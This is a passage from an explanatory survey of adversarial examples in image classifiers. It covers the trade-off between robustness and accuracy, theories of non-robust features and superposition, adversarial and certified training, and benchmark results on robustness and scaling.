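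Burfitt and colleagues trained small fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. They varied dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training, from 0 to 50%, and trained ten networks at each setting. In the convolutional networks, the boundary volume near training images was usually smallest at or just below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. On MNIST with the Adam optimiser, for example, the volume was smallest at 30% dropout and test accuracy was highest at 40%. The volume between classes, by contrast, generally rose with dropout.

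Fully connected networks had no consistent pattern. On Fashion MNIST, the volume near training images fell steadily as dropout increased, and accuracy was highest where the volume between classes reached a maximum. For convolutional networks, the results support only a looser association between volume and accuracy than the inverse proportionality described in the paper's abstract.

The experiments did not measure robustness, and a small volume near the training images would not guarantee it. On MNIST, the random points differ from a training image by up to 0.2 in each pixel, so their displacement along any one direction has a standard deviation of about 0.115. Gilmer and colleagues found an average distance of 1.3 between an image and the boundary for their network. A nearly flat boundary at that distance would be about 11 standard deviations away, so the random points would almost never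 come near it. The measured volume around that image would be practically zero, even though a chosen change of size 1.3 would make the network misclassify the image.

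## Predictive patterns that small changes can reverse

A network can also be fragile because it has learned real patterns in the data. Images may contain faint patterns that predict the label on both training examples and new ones, so any training method that rewards accuracy will teach the network to use them. If a change too small for people to notice can reverse such a pattern, it can also change the network's answer. Unlike fitting wrong labels, using these patterns improves test accuracy, and more data from the same source won't make the network rely on them less.

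### One strong coordinate and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem in which accuracy and robustness conflict. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The first coordinate of the input equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d coordinates is an independent normal variable with mean ηy and variance 1.

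Let p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03. The sign of a single weak coordinate matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign almost always matches the label.

An opponent who can change every coordinate by up to 2η, or 0.06, can subtract 0.06y from each weak coordinate. The average of the weak coordinates then has mean −0.03y and nearly always indicates the wrong label. The first coordinate is 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot change its sign.

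| Classifier | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the first coordinate | 95% | 95% |
| Sign of the weak coordinates' average | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Most accurate possible classifier | 99.95% | 0.6% |

Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with at least 1 − δ accuracy has at most pδ/(1 − p) accuracy under attack. For p = 0.95, a classifier with 96% accuracy can have at most 76% accuracy under attack, and one with 99% accuracy can have at most 19%.

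If an input has label 1 and its first coordinate is also 1, the attack makes its weak coordinates look like those of an input with label −1. This mismatch between the first coordinate and the weak ones also occurs naturally, in the 5% of inputs whose first coordinate disagrees with the label. To be accurate on those inputs, a classifier must follow the weak coordinates, so it follows them on the attacked inputs too.

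The theorem applies even to classifiers built with full knowledge of the distribution, so a shortage of examples does not cause the conflict. For a linear classifier with a standard loss and slightly larger η, Tsipras and colleagues prove that ordinary training gives over 99% accuracy without an attack but less than 1% with one. Adversarial training gives an accuracy of p with or without an attack.

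Whether the accurate classifier makes a mistake here depends on how we label the altered input. The large majority of natural inputs with the same coordinates have the label −1. We count the attack as successful because we keep the original label, reasoning that such a small change should not matter. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes fragility as a human-centred phenomenon because people choose which changes count as small.

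### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f from inputs to real numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For labels of 1 and −1:

- f is ρ-useful if E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, where ρ > 0.
- f is γ-robustly useful if E[inf y·f(x + v)] ≥ γ, where γ > 0 and the infimum runs over all permitted changes v.
- f is useful but non-robust if it is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

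In the example above, with changes of up to 0.06 per coordinate, the features have these values:

| Feature | Usefulness | Usefulness under attack |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| One weak coordinate | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Average of the weak coordinates, rescaled | 0.95 | −0.95 |

Ordinary training rewards only the usefulness in the middle column, so it has no reason to prefer the first coordinate to the average.

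This account differs from boundary tilting, in which the boundary turns towards directions that contribute little to accuracy. Suppose two classes have centres at (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), with standard deviations of 1 and 0.05 in the two coordinates. A boundary that uses only the first coordinate gives 84% accuracy and lies at a distance of 1 from each centre. Tilting it to make the best use of both coordinates raises accuracy to 98.7%, but makes the classifier fragile because the boundary is then only 0.125 from each centre.

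Ilyas and colleagues prove a general version for Gaussian classes. The fragility arises because the opponent measures the size of a change differently from how it compares with the data's spread in that direction. A shift of 0.1 in the second coordinate is small in Euclidean length but equals two standard deviations. For a fixed total variance, their measure of fragility is smallest when the variance is the same in every direction.

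Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objects that every distribution has non-robust features under Ilyas and colleagues' definition. For any robust feature, another function can agree with it on all the data but change sharply just outside the data. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, similarly constructs a non-robust feature by combining a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such features, but argue that their experiments rule them out as an explanation for their results.

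### Training on images with apparently wrong labels

Their main experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain patterns that help to classify ordinary images.

1. Train a ResNet-50 on the original images in the usual way.
2. For each training image, choose a target class, either at random or by moving to the next class in the list, so that every cat becomes a "deer".
3. Use projected gradient descent to find a small change that makes the network assign the target class. The L2 limit was 0.5 for CIFAR-10.
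4. Give the altered image the target label. To a person, it is now a picture of a cat with the label "deer".
5. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered images with their true labels.

Ilyas and colleagues ran this on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones.

| Training data | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
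|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% and about 11%. The next-class version is the more demanding test because it pairs the visible content of each training image with the wrong label. A network that relied on visible content would call a test cat a deer and score close to zero. The network scores 43.7% because it learned from the perturbations, and what it learned also applies to new, unaltered images. Ilyas and colleagues infer that the perturbations contain useful non-robust features and are not merely the result of overfitting.

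These features may have some meaning to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which labels computers would give to adversarial images. For most of the images, they guessed correctly much more often than chance would predict.

Nakkiran points out that the next-class result also implies a way to sabotage training. An attacker could alter each training image towards the next class but keep its correct label. By symmetry, a CIFAR-10 network trained on these images would label about 43.7% of new images as the previous class, such as labeling cats as birds.

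### Filtering the training images

A second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues removed non-robust features instead. For each training image x, they started from a different, randomly chosen image and changed it until an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer produced nearly the same activations for it as for x. They gave the new image x's label. The new image should contain the features that network uses, while its other features come from the random image and so are unrelated to the label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network.

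They then trained new networks on each set in the ordinary way. The table gives their accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test set.

| Training | No attack | L2 changes up to 0.25 | L2 changes up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, filtered by the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, filtered by the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
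| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy under the smaller attack from 4.49% to 48.20%, so ordinary training does not always produce a fragile network. But the filtered images were made using a network that was already robust, and the experiment does not provide a way to identify robust features without first training one. Training on the filtered images also recovers only part of that network's robustness.

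### Replies and perturbations that teach nothing

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several replies published in the online journal Distill in August 2019, Goh examined whether the perturbations also carry faint robust features. When the target labels are random, they are unrelated to the images' visible content, so even a slight push towards the target class creates a correlation. A linear classifier that used only provably robust features reached 23.5% on CIFAR-10 after training on the random-label images. This is a lower bound on what robust features could contribute to the 63.3% in the original experiment. Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, which matches the Restricted ImageNet figure. With next-class labels, the same method reached only 6.81%, which is below chance, so leakage does not explain the original result for those labels.

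Another objection is that the new network may simply copy the old one. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unaltered images that were all wrongly labelled, and it still generalised to the original test set. Wallace treats learning from perturbations as a special case of learning from a model's errors. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply that this supports their view. If a model mistakes a horse on a green background for a frog, a new network trained on that label still learns that green backgrounds suggest frogs. The new network would not be accurate on real test images if the features it copied did not predict real labels.

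Nakkiran's experiments show that not all perturbations contain useful features. His attack searches for a change that makes one network predict the target class while ten other networks, trained separately on the same task, still predict the true label. At each step, it lowers the sum of the first network's loss for the target label and the other networks' average loss for the true label.

He compared this with ordinary projected gradient descent on CIFAR-10, with perturbation limits of 8/255 for L-infinity and 2.5 for L2. He measured how often each attack fooled a freshly trained network into choosing the same target class, then repeated the next-class experiment. The last two columns give the new classifier's accuracy measured against the true label and against the next class.

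| Attack | Fools the original network | Fools a fresh network | Accuracy, true labels | Accuracy, next-class labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, ordinary | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| L-infinity, Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| L2, ordinary | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| L2, Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations exploit peculiarities of one network. They are no larger than ordinary adversarial perturbations and fool that network almost as often, but a classifier trained on images containing them learned the visible content and ignored the perturbations.

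Nakkiran also gives an example in which the data have no non-robust features in any reasonable sense. Each image is all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values range from about −1 to 1, and a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet18 trained on 10,000 images to 99.9% training accuracy gives a different prediction for almost every test image after changes of 0.01 per pixel. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, before it had fitted the wrong labels.

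Engstrom and colleagues reply that they claimed only that some fragility would remain after other causes were removed, not that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also argue that networks in their next-class experiment learned more from the perturbations than from the visible content. Nakkiran's ordinary L2 attack gave the same result, 33.2% against 27.3%, but his L-infinity attack gave the reverse, 23.7% against 40.4%. How much a new network learns from the perturbations therefore depends on the attack. None of these experiments measures what share of an ordinary network's fragility comes from useful features.

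### Why a network can learn from perturbations

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, explain how a perturbation can teach a new network. They study networks with one hidden layer of leaky ReLUs and fixed output weights, trained for an unlimited time on nearly perpendicular inputs. An earlier theorem by Frei and colleagues shows that such a network has a linear decision boundary. Apart from positive weights of similar size, which we can leave out, its answer at z is the sign of u·z, where

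u = y₁x₁ + … + y_N x_N.

The most damaging L2 change of length ε towards a target label t is therefore εt·u/‖u‖. This change is a weighted sum of all the training images, so it contains information about both classes even though it looks like noise.

Now train a second network on the altered images with their target labels tᵢ. Its boundary depends on the sum of the terms

tᵢ(xᵢ + εtᵢu/‖u‖) = tᵢxᵢ + εu/‖u‖.

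The two factors of tᵢ multiply to 1, so the perturbation adds the same vector for every example, whatever the target label. If the targets are random, the terms tᵢxᵢ mostly cancel while the perturbations add up, and the second network recovers the first network's decision boundary.

For example, 1,000 perpendicular training inputs might each have 3,000 coordinates and length √3,000, or about 55, with perturbations of length √3, or about 1.7. A new input, also of length 55, might correlate slightly and equally with every training input, positively for one class and negatively for the other. The perturbations then affect its score about 32 times as strongly as the mislabelled images do. For an original training input, the two effects are about equal, so the second network may still give it the wrong label. Kumano and colleagues prove that the two networks agree in the limit of large samples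 and dimensions, except on inputs that closely resemble a few training inputs and have little in common with the rest.

The argument also applies when only a few pixels change. With a linear boundary, the most effective sparse change alters the coordinates where u has its largest entries, and every example again adds the same vector. The table gives test accuracy in the experiments, which used deeper networks.

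| Perturbation | MNIST, random labels | MNIST, next class | CIFAR-10, random labels | CIFAR-10, next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 28.4% | 0.71% | 54.9% | 16.8% |
| L2 | 92.9% | 38.4% | 77.1% | 42.8% |
| L-infinity | 89.1% | 10.3% | 77.2% | 51.5% |

The networks clearly learned something from sparse (L0) perturbations when the labels were random. But Goh's objection about robust features applies to random labels, and the L0 results are far weaker with next-class labels. Kumano and colleagues also added perturbations to pure noise, so that the second network was trained without any real images. Its accuracy was 28% to 33% on MNIST but only about 10% on CIFAR-10, which is the level of guessing.

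The theory restricts the change to a length of order √(d/N), whereas the limits used in practice are typically of order √d. The theory also does not require the first network to have learned anything true. In one experiment, the original inputs and their labels were random, yet a second network trained on perturbed noise reproduced those labels almost perfectly. Perturbations can therefore pass on whatever a network has learned. The evidence that they contain real patterns comes from accuracy on new natural images.

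### Why perturbations transfer

If two networks learn the same fragile pattern, a change that reverses it will fool both. In the example by Tsipras and colleagues, any accurate classifier must rely on the weak coordinates, so subtracting 0.06y from each fools even classifiers trained on separate samples. This would explain why Szegedy and colleagues found that perturbations transferred between networks trained on different images.

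Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea with five network architectures. They trained each one on the next-class images made with a ResNet-50, then measured how often the ResNet-50's perturbations fooled a normally trained network of that architecture. Architectures that learned more from the perturbations were also fooled by them more often. Five architectures is a small sample, but Nakkiran's results fit the same trend. His perturbations didn't fool other networks, and a new classifier learned nothing useful from them.

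Shared patterns may not be the only cause of transfer. In Vardi and colleagues' theorem, for example, the harmful direction transfers between networks because they share a training set. Nakkiran's fresh networks had the same training data and architecture as the original one, so that overlap could partly explain his 52.1% and 82.5% transfer rates.

### Dense mixtures in the learned features

Another possibility is that the patterns in the data are robust but the network represents them badly. Allen-Zhu and Li's theory of feature purification assumes sparse data, in which each input combines a few patterns from a large collection. According to Microsoft Research's summary of their result, ordinary training gives each hidden unit a small "dense mixture" of many patterns. This mixture correlates with the average of the inputs but barely with any single input, so it has little effect on clean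 data.

Suppose there are 10,000 perpendicular patterns of length 1, and each input contains 25 of them with random signs. A unit has weight 1 on its own pattern and 0.03 on each of the others. On a clean input, the other patterns typically shift its response by only 0.15. But the vector of all 10,000 weights has a length of about 3.2, so an input change of length 0.32 in that direction shifts the response by 1. If the unit had weight only on its own pattern, the same shift would take a change of length 1.

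In this theory, adversarial training removes the mixtures, or purifies the features. Perturbations of ordinary networks should then look like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks should resemble recognisable patterns. Allen-Zhu and Li found this in image networks. They acknowledge that natural images have much more structure than sparsity alone and that deeper networks may need a different analysis. Feature averaging also follows from gradient training, but in that case a unit weights all the clusters of one class about equally.

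### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute fragility to superposition, which occurs when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The directions for different features then cannot all be perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This usually does little harm because few features are active at once, and a negative bias can suppress weak false activations.

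An opponent can make small false signals from many features add up. Suppose one feature's direction has an inner product of 0.2 with each of 99 others. If one of those others has strength 1, it adds a false signal of 0.2 to the first feature. If the opponent instead changes all 99 by 0.05, with matching signs, the false signal is 0.99. The total change has an L2 length of about 0.5.

Gorton and Lewis tested this on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They trained 30 networks, varying how often each feature appeared from 10% to 100% of inputs, because rarer features increase superposition. They then attacked the networks with input changes whose length was 10% of the average input's. Reconstruction errors under attack generally increased with superposition, but dipped where pairs of features shared one direction with opposite signs. Adversarial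 training reduced both the errors and the amount of superposition.

The networks in this experiment reconstruct their inputs and do not assign labels. Changing how often features occur also changes the test data, although Gorton and Lewis argue that this should weaken the trend they found.

Researchers looked for evidence in real classifiers, using ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet with different strengths of adversarial training. Superposition can't be measured directly in such networks, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity using a few features at a time. The approximation was better for the more robust networks. Projected gradient descent raised the average number of active features in the last group of layers from 126 to 351, while the gradient sign method raised it only to 128.

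Gorton and Lewis take better reconstruction as a sign of less superposition and know of no other explanation for it. But adversarial training might also improve reconstruction by removing non-robust features, which would leave the autoencoder fewer features to represent even if interference had not caused the fragility. They acknowledge that they cannot measure how much superposition contributes to fragility in real networks because they cannot change it directly.

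### A test that could separate the explanations

Adversarial training does not distinguish these accounts, because each predicts that it changes the network's features. Changing the number of hidden dimensions on constructed data would be more informative. Suppose all the patterns in the data are robust and sparse, every label is correct, and ordinary training continues until the network is accurate. If each account were the whole explanation, it would predict the following:

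| Network | Non-robust features | Feature purification | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hidden dimensions than patterns | stable | fragile | fragile |
| A separate dimension available for every pattern | stable | fragile | stable, if the network uses them |

If non-robust features are responsible, adding a faint but highly predictive pattern to the data should make even the larger network fragile. If superposition is the only cause, the network should stay stable as long as the new pattern also has its own dimension. The linear classifiers of Tsipras and colleagues are evidence against superposition being the only cause, since they are fragile but have no hidden layer in which features could interfere.

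## Training on neighbourhoods instead of points

To fit its training labels exactly, a classifier only has to give the right label at each training input. Adversarial training extends this requirement to every point in a ball around each input. This makes image classifiers much more robust, but a network that meets the stricter requirement on its training images can still be fragile around new ones.

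### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss J(θ; x, y). Mądry and colleagues replace the loss at each input with the highest loss within distance ε:

minimise over θ: E[ max J(θ; x + v, y) over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ ε ].

If the highest cross-entropy loss in the ball around a training image is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the true label gets more than half of the probability everywhere in the ball, so the classifier makes no errors there.

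1. For each image, search for a harmful change with projected gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 per pixel value and an L-infinity limit of 8/255.
2. Keep these changes fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered images and their original labels.
3. Move the weights a small distance against this gradient. The next time an image comes up, search again, because the old change may no longer work.

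Danskin's theorem justifies keeping the input changes fixed. If the loss is smooth and the search finds the true maximum, the gradient in step 2 also gives a descent direction for the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds exactly for ReLU networks, but the worst-case loss fell steadily in the experiments.

For example, a linear classifier with weights (1, 5) gives the input (1, 0.1), whose label is 1, a score of 1.5. If each coordinate can change by up to 0.2, the worst change moves the input to (0.8, −0.1) and lowers the score to 0.3. With logistic loss and a learning rate of 1, one ordinary training step on the original input changes the weights to (1.18, 5.02), while one adversarial step on the changed input changes them to (1.34, 4.96). The adversarial step lowers the second weight because the worst change makes the second coordinate negative.

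### Errors that the search misses

The search gives only a lower bound on the worst loss in the ball, so training can leave errors there that the search misses. One of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks was 50.0% accurate under a seven-step attack like the one used in training, but only 45.8% accurate under a 20-step attack. The seven-step attack therefore missed errors near at least 4.2% of the test images.

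A weak search does more harm during training than during testing, because the network adapts to it. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the one-step gradient sign method and a large ε, the networks learned to recognise the narrow range of altered images this method produces. They did poorly on ordinary images and had no robustness to projected gradient descent. With a small ε, the loss is often close enough to linear for one step to find nearly the same changes as many steps.

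### Robust on training images, fragile on new ones

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 until it classified every training image correctly, even under attack. On test images, its accuracy was about 87% when the images were unaltered but only 47% under the same kind of attack.

Training on neighbourhoods has the same problem as training on points, because it constrains the classifier only within n small balls instead of at n points. A ball of radius 8/255 contains only images that look almost identical to the one at its centre, so a new photograph is almost never inside one.

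Longer adversarial training can make a classifier less robust. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that the error on attacked test images reaches a minimum partway through training and then rises, while the loss on attacked training images keeps falling. They call this robust overfitting.

| Dataset | Permitted change | Lowest test error under attack | Error at the end of training |
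|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | L-infinity, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the minimum came shortly after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100. Cutting the rate more gradually did not remove the later rise. In ordinary training, by contrast, test error usually keeps falling after the network has fitted the training set.

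The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues used 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 training images to decide when to stop training a ResNet18, which gave an error of 46.9% under attack. Choosing the stopping point with the test set gave 46.7%, so the minimum is not just due to chance. When training ran to the end, penalties on large weights and two kinds of image augmentation gave higher errors, between 48.8% and 55.2%. Only extra data clearly improved on early stopping alone. Adding 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier, while still stopping early, reduced the error to 40.2%.

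Early stopping also accounts for some apparent progress in training methods. TRADES, a method that balances ordinary accuracy against robustness, had a reported error of 43.4% under attack. Rice and colleagues found that plain adversarial training had an error of 42.3% on the same architecture when they stopped it at the right time, and that the error of TRADES rose to 50.6% when they kept training. Wider networks generally did better, but they also overfitted.

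### When robustness needs more examples

Schmidt and colleagues prove that robust learning can require far more data than ordinary learning, even with correct labels and the best possible algorithm. In their model, the label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is yθ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. The unknown vector θ has length about √d, and σ is a small multiple of d^(1/4). One training example is then enough for 99% accuracy on new inputs.

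If an opponent can change each of an input's d coordinates by up to ε, on the order of ε²√d training examples are enough for 99% accuracy under attack. With fewer than on the order of ε²√d/log d examples, every learning algorithm has an average error of almost 1/2, about the same as ignoring the input.

The gap comes from small errors in the weights. Averaging yᵢxᵢ over n examples gives an estimate of θ in which each coordinate is off by about σ/√n. These errors mostly cancel on a new input, but they add up when an opponent moves every coordinate against the sign of its weight. When the errors dominate the weights, this lowers the score by about 0.8·εdσ/√n. A typical score is d, so n must be larger than about 0.64·ε²σ², which is of order ε²√d, to keep the score positive.

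For example, let d = 10,000, let every coordinate of θ be 1 or −1, and let σ = 5 and ε = 0.5.

| Training examples | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | below 0.01% |
| 4 | over 99.99% | 29% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 99.5% |

A classifier that uses the true θ is both accurate and robust here, so the only obstacle is too little data. In the model by Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, accuracy and robustness conflict however much data there is.

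The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the type of data. In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, each coordinate is either 1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to 1 or −1 does not, because rounding removes any change smaller than 1. MNIST pixels are mostly close to black or white, which may explain why robustness is much easier to achieve on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. Adding a rounding layer to an MNIST network made it almost as robust to changes of 0.1 per pixel as the best networks of the time.

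### Certified training and randomised smoothing

Certified training replaces the search for a worst-case input with an upper bound on the worst loss. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2024) describes the standard method, interval bound propagation. It gives each input coordinate a range of possible values, then computes the range of every unit, layer by layer. If x₁ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ is between −0.1 and 0.1, a unit that computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ has a value between 0.5 and 1.5. The network is certified at an input if the lowest possible score for the true label is higher than the highest possible score for every other label.

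The ranges can be much too wide because the method treats units as if they varied independently. If two units both equal x, which lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but the method gives a range from −1 to 1. Training on these loose bounds restricts the network more than necessary and lowers its accuracy on unchanged inputs. A method called SABR reduces this problem by searching for a harmful change and computing bounds only for a small box around it. The result is no longer an upper bound for the whole ball, so a separate verifier has to certify the network after training.

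A certificate covers every change to one input up to the stated size, including changes that no attack has found. It does not cover larger changes, changes measured in a different norm, or inputs that nobody has checked.

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in 2019, gives a guarantee without examining the network's layers. It builds a new classifier that adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and returns the network's most frequent label. If that label has a probability of at least p > 1/2 under the noise, no L2 change shorter than

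σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed answer, with Φ⁻¹ as in the bound for the sphere. The worst case is a flat boundary. Moving the input a distance r towards it reduces the label's probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which is still above 1/2 as long as r is below the stated radius.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the L2 radius is 0.58. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, this guarantees an L-infinity radius of only about 2.7/255. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the original network may still be fragile. Because the method estimates p from a finite number of noisy copies, the guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong.

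### Other norms and universal perturbations

Training a network against perturbations bounded in one norm can leave it fragile to perturbations bounded in another. Suppose two linear classifiers both have a score of 1 at some input. One uses a single weight of 1, and the other has a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 coordinates. By the formula for linear distances, both have a robust radius of 1 in the L2 norm, but in the L∞ norm the first has a radius of 1 and the second has a radius of 0.1.

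| Weights | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 weights of 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

Training against L-infinity changes favours the first classifier, although the second is ten times as robust to L1 changes.

Some robustness carries over to kinds of change not used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network only against L-infinity changes of 0.3, yet it still had fairly high accuracy under L2 changes of 4.5, which are large enough that some altered digits could confuse people. But that test used a gradient search, so the true accuracy may be lower. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 percentage points for ten CIFAR-10 networks trained against L-infinity changes. This figure is only a rough indication because the paper's list of these networks contains citation errors.

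A classifier is at least as robust to universal perturbations as it is to individually chosen changes of the same size and norm, because an opponent who must use one change for all images cannot cause more errors than one who can choose a different change for each. Robustness to universal perturbations does not guarantee robustness to individual changes, as the striped classifier showed.

Training only against universal perturbations is therefore easier and can reduce accuracy less. Xu and Singh train each image on harmful changes computed for other images in the batch, since a universal perturbation must work on several images at once. They put a small box around each change and apply interval bounds to it. Ordinary accuracy was up to 10.3 percentage points higher than with earlier certified training. In one comparison, a verifier could guarantee 35.62% accuracy under any universal perturbation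 of the permitted size, compared with 1.51% for networks trained against universal perturbations without certification. The verifier could not rule out that those networks fail on the other images, but this does not prove that they do.

A network can also be repaired after ordinary training. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, noticed that universal perturbations cause a few hidden units to dominate the deeper layers. They altered a small set of clean images to produce the same effect, then briefly trained networks on these images with their correct labels. Across seven networks, average accuracy under universal perturbations aimed at a chosen class rose from 12.6% to 69.3%, while ordinary accuracy fell by about two percentage points. These results do not show that the networks can resist changes made for individual images.

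### The best robust networks in 2026

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's collection of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 of RobustBench's adversarially trained networks with normally trained ones. The table gives the most robust network in each category and the highest accuracy of any normally trained network in the comparison.

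| Dataset and permitted change | Robust network, no attack | Robust network, under attack | Best normally trained network, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better ones may exist elsewhere. All four record holders use a method from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024). It takes an adversarially trained network and suppresses small variations of its hidden features around their averages. This raised the CIFAR-10 record from 73.71% to 75.28% and the ImageNet record from 59.56% to 62.12%.

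Normally trained networks have almost no accuracy under L-infinity changes of up to 8/255. In *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with changes of this size. Accuracy fell from 92.24% to 4.9% for the normally trained network and from 78.48% to 50.74% for the adversarially trained one. They used a single 20-step gradient attack, so a stronger test could lower both accuracies under attack.

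Part of the gap in ordinary accuracy between adversarially trained networks and the most accurate networks on unaltered images comes from architecture, since the two often have different designs. Where Bunzel could find a published accuracy for exactly the same architecture, adversarially trained networks were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 with the L-infinity limit, 4.0 on CIFAR-10 with the L2 limit, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These differences are approximate because the published figures come from different training recipes.

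High robustness scores can be misleading. Rice and colleagues list many defences that seemed to work until stronger attacks defeated them, including a large group that had only made gradients harder to follow. Scores for adversarially trained networks have been more reliable. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that BETA, a separately designed attack, gives about the same results as AutoAttack on top RobustBench networks. This agreement makes a large hidden weakness less likely but does not rule one out. Bunzel points out that an AutoAttack score does not measure robustness to other problems, such as blur or a shift in the kind of data.

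### Model size, data and compute

Mądry and colleagues found that very small MNIST networks learned nothing from adversarial training and gave every image the same label, although ordinary training made the same networks accurate. Larger networks reached a lower worst-case loss, as one would expect from the theoretical bounds on network size.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured the effects of scale on CIFAR-10 for L-infinity changes of up to 8/255. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. The test loss closely followed the formula

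A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The last term, E, is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and images, and it was lower when the synthetic images were more realistic. With good synthetic images, the best use of extra compute was to increase N and D at about the same rate, each roughly as the square root of the compute.

A larger network is therefore not always better. The previous record holder had 267 million parameters and reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. With the same training compute, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.59% using 79 million parameters and more images. Their best network, trained with more compute on 500 million samples, reached 73.71% under attack and 93.68% without one. Amini and colleagues later improved this network.

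The formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%, even with unlimited realistic data. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with somewhat more than 10²¹ for the paper's best network. The exact figures are uncertain because this estimate extrapolates over almost nine orders of magnitude, but it suggests that scaling up existing methods will not be a practical solution.

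Part of the remaining error may come from the test itself. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled the best network. They judged 727 of these invalid because the labelled object was no longer clear or the image looked like something else. If people correctly classified every image that the network did, their average accuracy on the full altered test set would be about 90%.

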